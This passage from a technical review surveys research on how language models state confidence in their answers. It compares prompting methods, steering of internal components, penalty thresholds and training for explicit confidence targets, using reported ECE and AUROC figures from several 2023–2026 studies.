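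The result is weaker evidence that ignoring the answer causes overconfidence. ConfTuner, an earlier fine-tuning method, reached a higher AUROC than the new method in both Gemma and Mistral on all three question sets, even though it trains ratings to match correctness without contrasting two answers.

### What raises the rating inside a model?

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the internal components that produce high ratings of the models' own answers in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately.

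The models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues replaced wrong answers with the right ones and selected the cases where this made low ratings much more likely. By comparing the model's internal activity before and after the replacement, they identified the components that contributed most to the high rating. They disabled these components one at a time to see which were important. The important ones were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across question sets.

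In a follow-up test on Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the model's answer with a different wrong answer, or with an unrelated phrase of similar length, lowered confidence about as much as replacing it with the right one. The components therefore seem to respond to whether the text is the model's original answer, regardless of whether it is correct, which may explain why even a right answer lowered confidence.

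This resembles ownership bias, but the researchers had selected the cases where confidence dropped most sharply. In other cases, the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different.

To test whether the components cause high ratings, Zhao and colleagues changed the activity of the top ten while the model was writing its rating. They subtracted part of the average difference between the original and replaced answers. These are the results at the best strength for each model and question set:

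| ECE | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 0.65 | 0.07 |

PopQA is a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. The drop is strong evidence that these components raise the ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings became more informative. Platt scaling, which converts the ratings using a curve fitted to graded answers, achieved a lower ECE in all four comparisons without changing the model's internals. It normally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The study doesn't report AUROC for either method.

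### Phrases in the reasoning

Confidence may also depend on the words a model writes before it answers. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and looked for phrases in their reasoning that were associated with high or low confidence. In a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, "looking" and "options answer" were associated with higher confidence, and "consider" and "really stuck" with lower.

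They measured token confidence after the reasoning, so the results may not apply to stated confidence.

Telling the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence lowered the ECE in six of the seven models, and telling them to use those phrases lowered it in five. Ozaki and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence, but the ECE fell with both instructions, so any extra instruction about wording may have some effect. Qwen2.5's accuracy also rose from 27% to 50% when it was told to avoid the phrases, which would reduce its overconfidence even if its confidence stayed the same.

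The effect on discrimination wasn't stable either. In the main test, avoiding the phrases raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 mini by about 0.2. When the researchers took the phrases from three question sets and tested them on two others, the AUROC of both models fell by more than 0.15.

### Which causes can a prompt reach?

Prompt wording can affect ownership bias, because the bias depends on where the answer appears and whose answer the prompt says it is. Someone who wants a second rating can paste the answer into a new chat and ask how likely "the answer" is to be right. The new rating should be lower, but they would need to test it on graded questions to find out whether it also predicts errors better. If suggestibility is a cause, showing the model several possible answers instead of one should reduce its effect.

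Reward models and grading affect the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A prompt can make the model state lower confidence, but it can't change the weights. Adjusting the model's internal components also requires access to the weights, so users of commercial models can't do it. Prompts also seem mostly unable to make a model's confidence rating depend on its answer, since telling the model to consider its answer had little effect, while fine-tuning had a large one.

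That last judgment is based on results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it may be too pessimistic for leading models. The small models' ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones at the start, while GPT-5.2's did so fairly well in Dai and Wang's experiment with rating scales. GPT-5.2's ratings may depend more on its answer than the small models' ratings do, or it may just be better at recognizing hard questions. Nobody has run the answer-swapping test on a leading model of 2026. The test needs only a prompt that supplies different answers to the same question and asks for a rating of each, so it can be run without access to the weights.

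## Which ways of asking for confidence make the estimate more accurate?

For users who see only a model's text, asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree has the best record of separating right answers from wrong ones. Other methods, such as asking for several guesses or for an estimate before the answer, often greatly lower the expected calibration error (ECE), but there is much less evidence that they help identify which answers are wrong.

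### Several guesses instead of one

People become less overconfident when they consider other possible answers before committing to one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) applied this finding from psychology to language models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Their prompt begins "Provide your {k} best guesses and the probability that each is correct", with a number in place of k, and the model lists its guesses and probabilities in one reply. The guess with the highest probability counts as its answer. This method, called top-k prompting, adds only a few words to a plain request.

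With four guesses, the ECE fell on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and on the common misconceptions of TruthfulQA:

| ECE | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2, TruthfulQA | 0.345 | 0.274 |

On TriviaQA, these models' ECE was already below 0.08, and four guesses made little difference.

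Much of the improvement on SciQ doesn't require the extra guesses. Tian and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power, chosen using a fifth of the graded answers. With a single guess, this lowered the ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084 in GPT-3.5 and from 0.201 to 0.084 in GPT-4. Temperature scaling can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence.

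The extra guesses helped less with ranking answers by confidence. The researchers measured this by starting with the answers a model was most confident in, adding the rest in decreasing order of confidence, and averaging the accuracy at each step. Across five models and three question sets, four guesses raised this score in 5 of 15 comparisons and lowered it in 9. The score also depends on how many answers are right overall, so it doesn't measure discrimination alone.

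Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, did report AUROC, and their results are kinder to top-k prompting. These are GPT-3.5's averages over five sets of questions, on grade-school math (GSM8K), dates, everyday reasoning, law and business ethics:

| GPT-3.5 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence at once | 51% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning first | 67% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
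| Several guesses | 45% | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning first, agreement of five runs | not reported | 0.19 | 0.73 |

Asking for several guesses raised the AUROC by 9 points here, so the lower ECE didn't come only from reducing confidence on every answer. But the answers were worse. GPT-3.5 solved 23% of GSM8K problems when asked for several guesses and 80% when it reasoned first, presumably because a prompt that asks only for guesses leaves no room for working through the problem.

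The gain in discrimination hasn't carried over well to newer models. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked four small open models for ten guesses at each TriviaQA question. Three of the four had a lower AUROC than when asked for a plain percentage, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.79 to 0.60. Ten guesses may be too many, since Tian and colleagues never asked for more than four.

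### Reasoning before the rating

Xiong and colleagues told models to "analyze step by step" before giving an answer and a confidence rating. As the table shows, GPT-3.5's ECE fell by about 16 points and its accuracy rose by 16, while its AUROC did not change. The ECE fell because the model kept rating its confidence between 80% and 100% while getting more answers right.

The results on individual question sets fit this explanation. On GSM8K, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 80% and cut the ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but the AUROC dropped from 0.65 to 0.55. On business ethics, where reasoning lowered accuracy from 67% to 61%, the ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30. In the most extreme case, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the GSM8K problems right and gave every answer 100% confidence, so its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence gave no indication of which answers to check.

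Tian and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning either, even on expected calibration error (ECE). Their questions were mostly factual, and reasoning doesn't help much with recalling a name.

A variant has the model rate its confidence in each step of its reasoning, then multiplies the ratings. Five steps rated 95% give 0.95⁵, or 77%. This assumes that the steps fail independently and that any failure makes the answer wrong, so a longer solution automatically gets a lower rating. Compared with ordinary reasoning, the variant raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.60 and barely changed its average ECE. On GSM8K, ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.22.

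None of these models were trained to reason at length, as is now common. In the LifeEval test, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the task far better than chat models did, so the effect of asking GPT-3.5 to "think step by step" is a poor guide to how reasoning affects their confidence.

### Asking several times

Repeated sampling only requires asking the same question in several new chats and using the agreement between the answers as the confidence. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, five runs with reasoning raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73, the largest gain of any method they tried on that model.

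Much of this gain comes from arithmetic. On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93, probably because correct calculations all reach the same number while wrong ones vary. On the other four datasets, repeated sampling averaged 0.68, about the same as the 0.67 for top-k prompting, which needs only one call. Adding runs helped, but less and less as the number approached thirteen.

The prompt can vary between runs. Paraphrasing the question each time gave an average AUROC of 0.69. So did adding a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer, on the theory that a model changes its answer more easily when it is unsure. Tentative hints worked better than confident ones or ones that cited an authority, possibly because the stronger hints made the model change answers it would otherwise have got right. *CaliDist* (2026) extends this idea by adding distracting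 information to the prompt and scaling the original confidence according to how much the answer and the stated confidence change.

Xiong and colleagues recommend combining repeated runs with top-k prompting. One of their ways of doing so, Pair-Rank, ignores the stated probabilities and uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses. It looks for the probabilities P that best explain those orders, assuming that

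chance of listing u before v = P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

Pair-Rank gives Paris 80% if the model lists Paris before Lyon in four runs out of five and never guesses anything else. With GPT-4, its average calibration error (ECE) was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for counting agreement, but it was practically no better at separating correct answers from errors (AUROC of 0.68 and 0.67).

Repeated sampling still works better than P(True) in some newer models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that ten runs gave an AUROC of 0.75 in both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while P(True) gave 0.64 and 0.62. In Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, though, P(True) did much better than ten runs, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.74.

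Too few runs can also make calibration worse. Xu and colleagues used three runs and weighted each by the confidence the model stated. In all three of their main models, the ECE was 6 to 7 points higher than with a plain request. With three runs, the confidence in an answer can hardly fall below a third, which is too high for questions the models mostly get wrong.

### Facts first, then reflection

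A person who reasons from the first fact that comes to mind may become too attached to it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by making the model collect its facts before it reasons. The procedure has four steps:

1. The prompt gives the question, such as which languages Jamaicans speak, and asks "What are the facts needed to answer this question?"
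2. It asks for the sources of those facts.
3. It asks the model to reason from them.
4. It asks for a final answer.

The researchers then measured confidence with all of this text still in the prompt. Most of the tests used text-davinci-003, on yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?") and short factual ones. They averaged the results for token confidence and P(True). They left stated confidence out of the main results because it had performed worst in an earlier comparison, so the results give little information about the number a user would see.

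The average ECE fell from 0.303 to 0.228, or by 25% (the paper's abstract gives 23.5%). There is some evidence on discrimination too, although the researchers present it as a second measure of calibration. They define the MacroCE as

MacroCE = ½ × [(1 − average confidence in right answers) + average confidence in wrong answers]

If a prompt lowers every rating by 14 points, the error on right answers rises by 14 and the error on wrong answers falls by 14, so the MacroCE doesn't change. It improves only when the gap between average confidence in right answers and average confidence in wrong answers widens. The full procedure lowered the MacroCE from 54.6 to 47.0 on a scale of 100. By the definition, the gap widened by about 15 points. However, one value in the paper is 106.3, which is impossible for an average, so the researchers may have added the two errors without halving the sum. In that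 case, the gap widened by about 8 points.

The result depends on both the question about sources and the reflection step. Without the question about sources, the MacroCE was 60.5, and without the reflection step it was 70.5, both worse than with no procedure at all. It is unclear why asking for sources matters so much, since the model writes them from memory and may invent them. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning also worsened the MacroCE, to 62.3, but barely changed the ECE.

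With FaR, the model also added remarks such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence" to 8.8% of its answers, compared with 3.9% with step-by-step reasoning. Only 25% of the FaR answers with such a remark were right, against 67% of the others, so the remarks were a useful warning. With step-by-step reasoning the difference was much smaller, 60% against 70%. FaR's 25% may be too low, because the researchers required an exact match with the expected answer and could have marked a right answer wrong for including a remark.

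The same figures imply that about 63% of all answers were right with FaR, which takes four replies, and about 70% with step-by-step reasoning, which takes one. The scoring may also explain this gap. FaR lowered both the ECE and the MacroCE in three open models with 13 billion parameters, but those models date from 2023.

### Estimating before answering

Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), the method Xu and colleagues used in their persona experiments, uses separate prompts for confidence and answers. The confidence prompt only has the model "estimate how many questions you can answer correctly" out of ten. This adds one short call for every ten questions.

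AFCE was compared with other prompts on the same science questions, covering three subjects at three levels of difficulty. One of those prompts, a quiz-style prompt, has the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. It differs from AFCE only in asking for the answers and the estimate together.

| Average ECE over nine subjects | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
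| One question, answer and confidence together | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.270 |
| One question, several guesses | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.172 |
| Ten questions, answers and estimate together | 0.179 | 0.387 | 0.247 |
| Ten questions, estimate alone (AFCE) | 0.132 | 0.138 | 0.145 |

These averages are calculated from the results for individual subjects. The GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet figures are swapped in the paper's column of averages, so the paper reports that AFCE cut GPT-4o's ECE by 58% compared with a plain request. The correct reduction is 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

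In GPT-4o, about half of the improvement comes from asking about ten questions at once, and the other half from leaving out the answers. In the other two models, nearly all of the improvement comes from leaving out the answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers interferes with judging them, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that a model can't be biased toward its own answers when it hasn't given any.

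AFCE improves calibration mainly on hard subjects, and it can make calibration worse on easier ones. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B got 90% of the questions right, AFCE raised its ECE from 0.014 to 0.171. Some of that error must be underconfidence, because a model that is right 90% of the time can overestimate its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE on the same subject rose from 0.042 to 0.171. GPT-4o didn't have this problem on college biology, but its ECE on high school biology doubled to 0.061.

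AFCE also made GPT-4o underconfident on a hard set. On 100 SimpleQA questions, its average estimate was 25% and its accuracy was 36%. That 11-point gap is still much smaller than the 56-point gap with the plain request, when GPT-4o was 87% confident and 31% accurate. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for AFCE, which is impossible with these averages because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between them.

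Little is known about whether AFCE improves discrimination. Xu and colleagues report no AUROC, and a single estimate for ten questions gives no way to rank the answers within the group. AFCE did help GPT-4o tell easy subjects from hard ones. Its average estimate ranged from 99% on high school biology to 51% on expert chemistry, where its accuracy was 38%. When it also had to answer the questions in the same prompt, its estimate for expert chemistry was 69%. The other two models' confidence varied less with difficulty.

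AFCE has apparently not been tested on one question at a time. The closest test used groups of five questions instead of ten. Xu and colleagues saw no substantial difference, but GPT-4o's average ECE rose from 0.132 to 0.172, so AFCE's advantage may depend partly on group size. Each ECE is also calculated from few estimates, only about ten for a subject like college physics.

### Supplying the alternatives

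Some methods show the model wrong answers. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked six models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, once without answer options and once with the correct answer and three plausible wrong answers (distractors) to choose from. GPT-4o mini wrote the distractors.

Giving GPT-4o four answer options cut its ECE from 0.450 to 0.037, mainly because its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. Recognizing an answer among four is much easier than recalling it. GPT-4o's average confidence was at most 80% without the options and at least 70% with them, so it fell by at most 10 points while accuracy rose by 38. Its usual level of confidence happened to be close to its accuracy on the easier test. The small open models got only about 45% right even with the options, and their ECE remained near 0.37.

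People can use this method only on questions whose answers they already know, because the right answer has to be among the options. With the options, GPT-4o also got 137 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Chhikara doesn't report AUROC.

### Having the model invent the alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin get around this with Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), which has the model produce the distractors itself. The method is designed to correct for suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept almost any claim about a subject it knows little about. The more confident the model is in the rival answers, the less its confidence in the first answer means.

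The model first answers the question and produces several other possible answers. A separate prompt for each answer then says "State your confidence that the candidate answer is correct". Separate prompts are essential. In top-k prompting, the model sees all its guesses together and can make the probabilities add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which hides the problem. If c₀ is the confidence in the main answer and cᵢ the confidence in each alternative, then:

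normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)

The weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, prevents double counting. A small separate program sets it by judging whether statements agree or conflict. For a question about what a character in a James Bond film kept in her cello case, "a jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" counted about half each because they mean nearly the same thing. "A secret weapon" counted very little because it doesn't conflict with the main answer, "a gun".

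The correction can be drastic. In one example, they asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered two, with 100% confidence, but the right answer is three. It was also 100% confident in one, three, four, six, seven, eight and nine years, and 80% confident in five and ten. The weighted total is 9.56, so the normalized confidence is 1 / 9.56, or about 10%. If the model had rejected all the alternatives, the total would have been 1 and its confidence would have stayed at 100%.

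DINCO then averages this figure with the agreement among repeated answers. For instance, if two of six answers were "two years", the final confidence would be (10% + 33%) / 2, or about 22%.

This correction, unlike a uniform reduction in confidence, can improve discrimination if the total is higher when the model is wrong, as it usually was for Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, DINCO raised AUROC by 6 to 13 points over plain percentages in all four small models. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.86 and ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.12.

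DINCO also gives nearly every answer a different confidence rating, so a user can set a stricter limit on which answers to accept. With P(True), Qwen3-8B gave 24% of its wrong answers the highest possible rating, so a user who accepted only top-rated answers would still have accepted those.

These results required access to the model's probabilities, which DINCO uses to find the most likely alternative answers. For commercial models that return only text, Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask for a list of candidate answers instead, and use stated percentages. The two versions perform very differently on SimpleQA:

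| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Ten guesses with probabilities | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Agreement of repeated answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Token confidence | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| DINCO, with probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
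| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

In both models, the text-only version is better calibrated than repeated answers (lower ECE) but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower AUROC). In GPT-4.1 it is even slightly worse at this than P(True). The Tunisian example suggests a reason. If a model accepts nearly every number in a list, the division pushes its confidence toward 10% whether or not the answer is right. For someone with only a chat window, repeating the question is a better use of the same effort.

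DINCO may also be unnecessary for finding errors in short answers if the token probabilities are available. Token confidence, which takes a single call, had a slightly higher AUROC than DINCO in both commercial models, though it did worse in the small open ones. Token confidence is less suited to long text, because a true statement can be worded in many ways, each of them improbable. For biographies, the researchers split the text into separate claims and compared DINCO with repeated sampling instead. In Qwen3-8B, DINCO had an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.162 for repeated sampling, but both had an AUROC of 0.77.

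DINCO took about a third more computation than ten repeated answers, but in Qwen3-8B even a hundred repeated answers were less well calibrated than DINCO with five repeated answers and five alternatives. Without the program that sets the weights, the ECE of the normalized confidence rose from 0.17 to 0.36, so anyone who tries this by hand has to check that the alternatives are different answers.

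## Do warnings, penalties and stated confidence thresholds work without training?

Warnings, penalties and stated confidence thresholds work only partly without training. Telling a model to be careful usually changes how often it expresses doubt or declines to answer, but does much less to make it doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones. With prompting alone, models also follow a numerical threshold only loosely. Training a model on its own graded answers makes it better at singling out its wrong answers and following a threshold, though the gains shrink on unfamiliar questions.

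### Threats, challenges and explanations

Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, tested a threat on three small vision-language models, which accept images as well as text: "You will be punished if the answer is not right but you say certain". The models answered 500 to 550 questions from each of three sets and marked every answer certain or uncertain. Another version of the prompt asked the models to explain each answer before marking it.

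The table gives the share of all answers that were wrong but marked certain. The last row is for Qwen2.5, the text-only counterpart of Qwen2.5-VL, on Dyn-VQA questions reworded so that they don't need the picture. For example, "on this planet" beside a photograph becomes "on Mars".

| Wrong but marked "certain" | Plain prompt | Threat | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Dyn-VQA | 13.5% | 20.8% | 8.2% |
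| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Visual7W | 32.6% | 36.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU Pro | 37.6% | 38.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Dyn-VQA in words | 9.9% | 1.8% | 24.7% |

The threat made the vision-language model more overconfident on all three sets. Ding and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction following in small vision-language models, and the threat did reduce overconfidence in the 72-billion-parameter version.

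The threat's apparent success with the text-only model came from the model marking 96% of its answers uncertain, including about nine in ten of the right ones. Of the 24 or so answers it still called certain, 58% were right, compared with 53% under the plain prompt. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance. This is the same blanket cut in confidence as in the earlier worked example, but with only two levels of confidence.

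DeepSeek's text-only model responded better. The share of its answers that were wrong but marked certain fell from 64% to 53%, and it didn't mark more of its right answers as uncertain. So a threat can make the certainty marks more informative, but a user couldn't have predicted from these results which model it would work on.

The challenge prompt put "I don't think your answer is right" before the request for confidence. Unlike a user's objection in conversation, it was meant to change the confidence rating, not the answer. LLaVA-1.5, another of the three models, then rejected every answer it had given. On Dyn-VQA this raised its alignment, the share of answers whose confidence rating matches whether they were correct, from 25% to 90%. LLaVA got only about a tenth of those questions right, so rejecting every answer matched the outcome about 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL's alignment rose from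 33% to 81% on the same hard set, but fell slightly on Visual7W and by 7 points on MMMU Pro, where it gets more answers right.

Asking for an explanation first worked best of the three, at least in Qwen2.5-VL. Part of the improvement came from better answers, as the model's accuracy on MMMU Pro rose from 46% to 53%. In the text-only model, asking for an explanation first more than doubled the share of confident errors. LLaVA mostly gave no explanation when asked, and its alignment fell on all three datasets.

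### Using cautious and confident instructions together

*SteerConf* (2025) asks the same question under several instructions, ranging from very cautious to very confident, so that the result doesn't depend on any single instruction being right. It then combines the replies according to how consistent the answers and confidence ratings are across instructions.

Suppose a model rates one answer 70%, 90% and 95% under cautious, neutral and confident instructions, and rates another 20%, 90% and 95%. A plain request would give both answers 90%. The second rating falls much further under the cautious instruction, which may mean the model has less support for that answer. If the cautious instruction instead took 20 points off every answer, the extra replies would not change the ranking. The method works only if the instructions shift some ratings more than others and those differences are related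 to errors. It resembles repeated sampling with misleading hints, and like that method it needs one call for every instruction.

### Making hedges match internal uncertainty

Many users never ask for a number and rely on whether the model writes "is" or "may be". Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether this wording follows the model's internal uncertainty. They split each response into separate claims and had another model score how decisively it made each one, from 0 to 1. For internal confidence they drew 20 more responses to the same question and measured how many did not contradict the claim. For a response with N claims:

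faithfulness = 1 − (1 / N) × Σₙ |decisivenessₙ − confidenceₙ|

A model that writes "Obama was born in 1961" without hedging, but gives other years in half of its repeated responses, scores about 0.5 on that claim. The overall score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model can't score well just by having high confidence in most of its claims.

Without special instructions, the models were decisive nearly always, even when their answers to the same question varied between attempts. The table shows averages over ten question sets for four of the 19 models. The right-hand column uses whichever plain instruction to express uncertainty worked best on each set, so it slightly overstates how well these instructions work.

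| Faithfulness | No instruction | Best plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |

These gains, such as the rise from 0.46 to 0.64, could come from more hedging overall, without the hedges being better placed. By the formula, a model that is fully decisive about everything scores 0.5, and one that hedges every claim to the same middling degree scores 0.75, which is higher than every average in the table. Neither model's hedging distinguishes claims it is likely to get right from those it isn't. The exact wording of the instruction made no consistent difference across models.

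Liu and colleagues then had a language model write longer instructions based on human metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. These tell the model to reflect on its confidence and include its uncertainty in the answer. A single prompt of this kind can be used for every subject. The researchers report that faithfulness improved by up to 61%, and that human judges preferred the resulting responses to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

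The 61% is a best case, and the measure has the weakness just described, so the human preference is probably stronger evidence. Neither result shows that the model hedges more when it is wrong. The measure, like any based on repeated answers, misses mistakes that the model makes every time. The researchers also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make hedges less faithful to the model's internal uncertainty.

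### Stating the cost of a mistake

A warning doesn't specify how cautious the model should be. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating an explicit confidence target in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a given threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

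The penalty makes the threshold the best place to switch. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The denominator is positive for any t below 1, so the result is above zero only when p is greater than t. When p is less than t, declining to answer is better. Setting t = 0 gives the ordinary grading that rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this grading.

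At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

A model that puts the chance at 90% expects to gain 0.6 points by answering:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6

So the model answers, which is the correct way to follow the instruction. Its estimate of its accuracy implies a gain of 60 points over a hundred such questions, but it loses 60. A penalty in the prompt can discourage guessing when the model's estimate of its chance of being right is low, but it can't correct an estimate that is too high. Someone who knew how inflated the estimates were could compensate by setting a higher threshold, but measuring the inflation again requires a set of graded answers.

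Kalai and colleagues' proposal is mainly about how to grade models. They want existing benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in their instructions, as some school exams state the penalty for wrong answers. A developer could then choose one model that does well at every threshold, instead of guessing how much caution the graders want. They leave open whether current models would adjust their answers to the stated threshold.

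### Do models follow a threshold in the prompt?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four options, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers first made the models answer every question, recorded their token confidence and adjusted it to match accuracy. They then repeated the questions with an option to decline.

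In one condition, the prompt urged caution without giving a number, saying it's "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its other answers stayed the same, it withheld about 337 right answers to avoid about 229 wrong ones. It chose poorly which questions to decline, given that its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. The prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which may have encouraged GPT-4o to decline too often.

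In another condition the prompt set a threshold from 0% to 100%. The model had to rate its chance of being right privately, answer if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise ask for help. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, so they do respond to the number. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to find the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline. Leaving out a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, it is:

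switching threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

| GPT-4o's confidence | Ideal switching threshold | Actual switching threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 95% | 95% | 73% |

GPT-4o was therefore far too cautious by this standard. Its switch from answering to declining was also gradual. The fitted curve implies that, at 80% confidence, it would decline about 68% of the time with a 70% threshold, when it should answer, and about 80% of the time with a 90% threshold, when it should decline.

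GPT-4o may still have followed the instruction, at least in part. The instruction referred to its private confidence rating, while the researchers compared its behavior with adjusted token confidence. If the private rating was lower, some of its apparent caution came from following the instruction. Either way, for the user, "answer only if you are 70% sure" didn't make it behave like a model that is 70% sure.

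The same prompt can also fail in another model. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They kept the one that worked best. Even with that paraphrase, Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold, whereas GPT-4o and Qwen gave theirs too much. Only DeepSeek's model weighted the two about equally.

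In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity to make it more or less confident. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest, which is strong evidence that confidence controls the decision to answer. But its accuracy on the questions it answered was not much higher at the lowest setting (59.2%) than at the highest (53.7%), so low confidence was only a weak sign that an answer would be wrong.

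There is less evidence on newer models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) had models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, choose whether to solve each of 490 math problems or hand it to a stronger system. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right in a separate run, and some chose to solve nearly all of them. The researchers used one prompt and note that others might do better. Guessing rates on AA-Omniscience also vary widely even though every model gets the same instruction, which suggests that how well an instruction works depends heavily on the model.

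### Training a model to follow the threshold

An instruction to be cautious gives a model no information about which of its answers are wrong. Training can provide that information, because the model attempts thousands of questions with known answers and receives rewards that depend on the results.

One team trained a model with a different threshold in each prompt and Kalai and colleagues' scoring as the reward, but the model behaved the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) later traced the failure to a routine step in the arithmetic.

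The usual training method samples a group of responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong and half are refusals, the rewards are −1 and 0 at a threshold of 50%, and −9 and 0 at 90%. The calculation turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the heavier penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals together, and those were rare.

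He and colleagues dropped the division, which exposed another problem. The penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a few questions can dominate the training. The researchers therefore gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds. This doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because every reward at a given threshold is multiplied by the same positive number.

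The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 math and general-knowledge questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. In the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, raising the stated confidence threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of declined questions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the rest from about 68% to 81%. A model trained only to answer correctly hardly changed over the same range. On competition mathematics, the model trained with thresholds responded to changes as small as one percentage point, and at low thresholds it withheld many wrong answers but almost no right ones.

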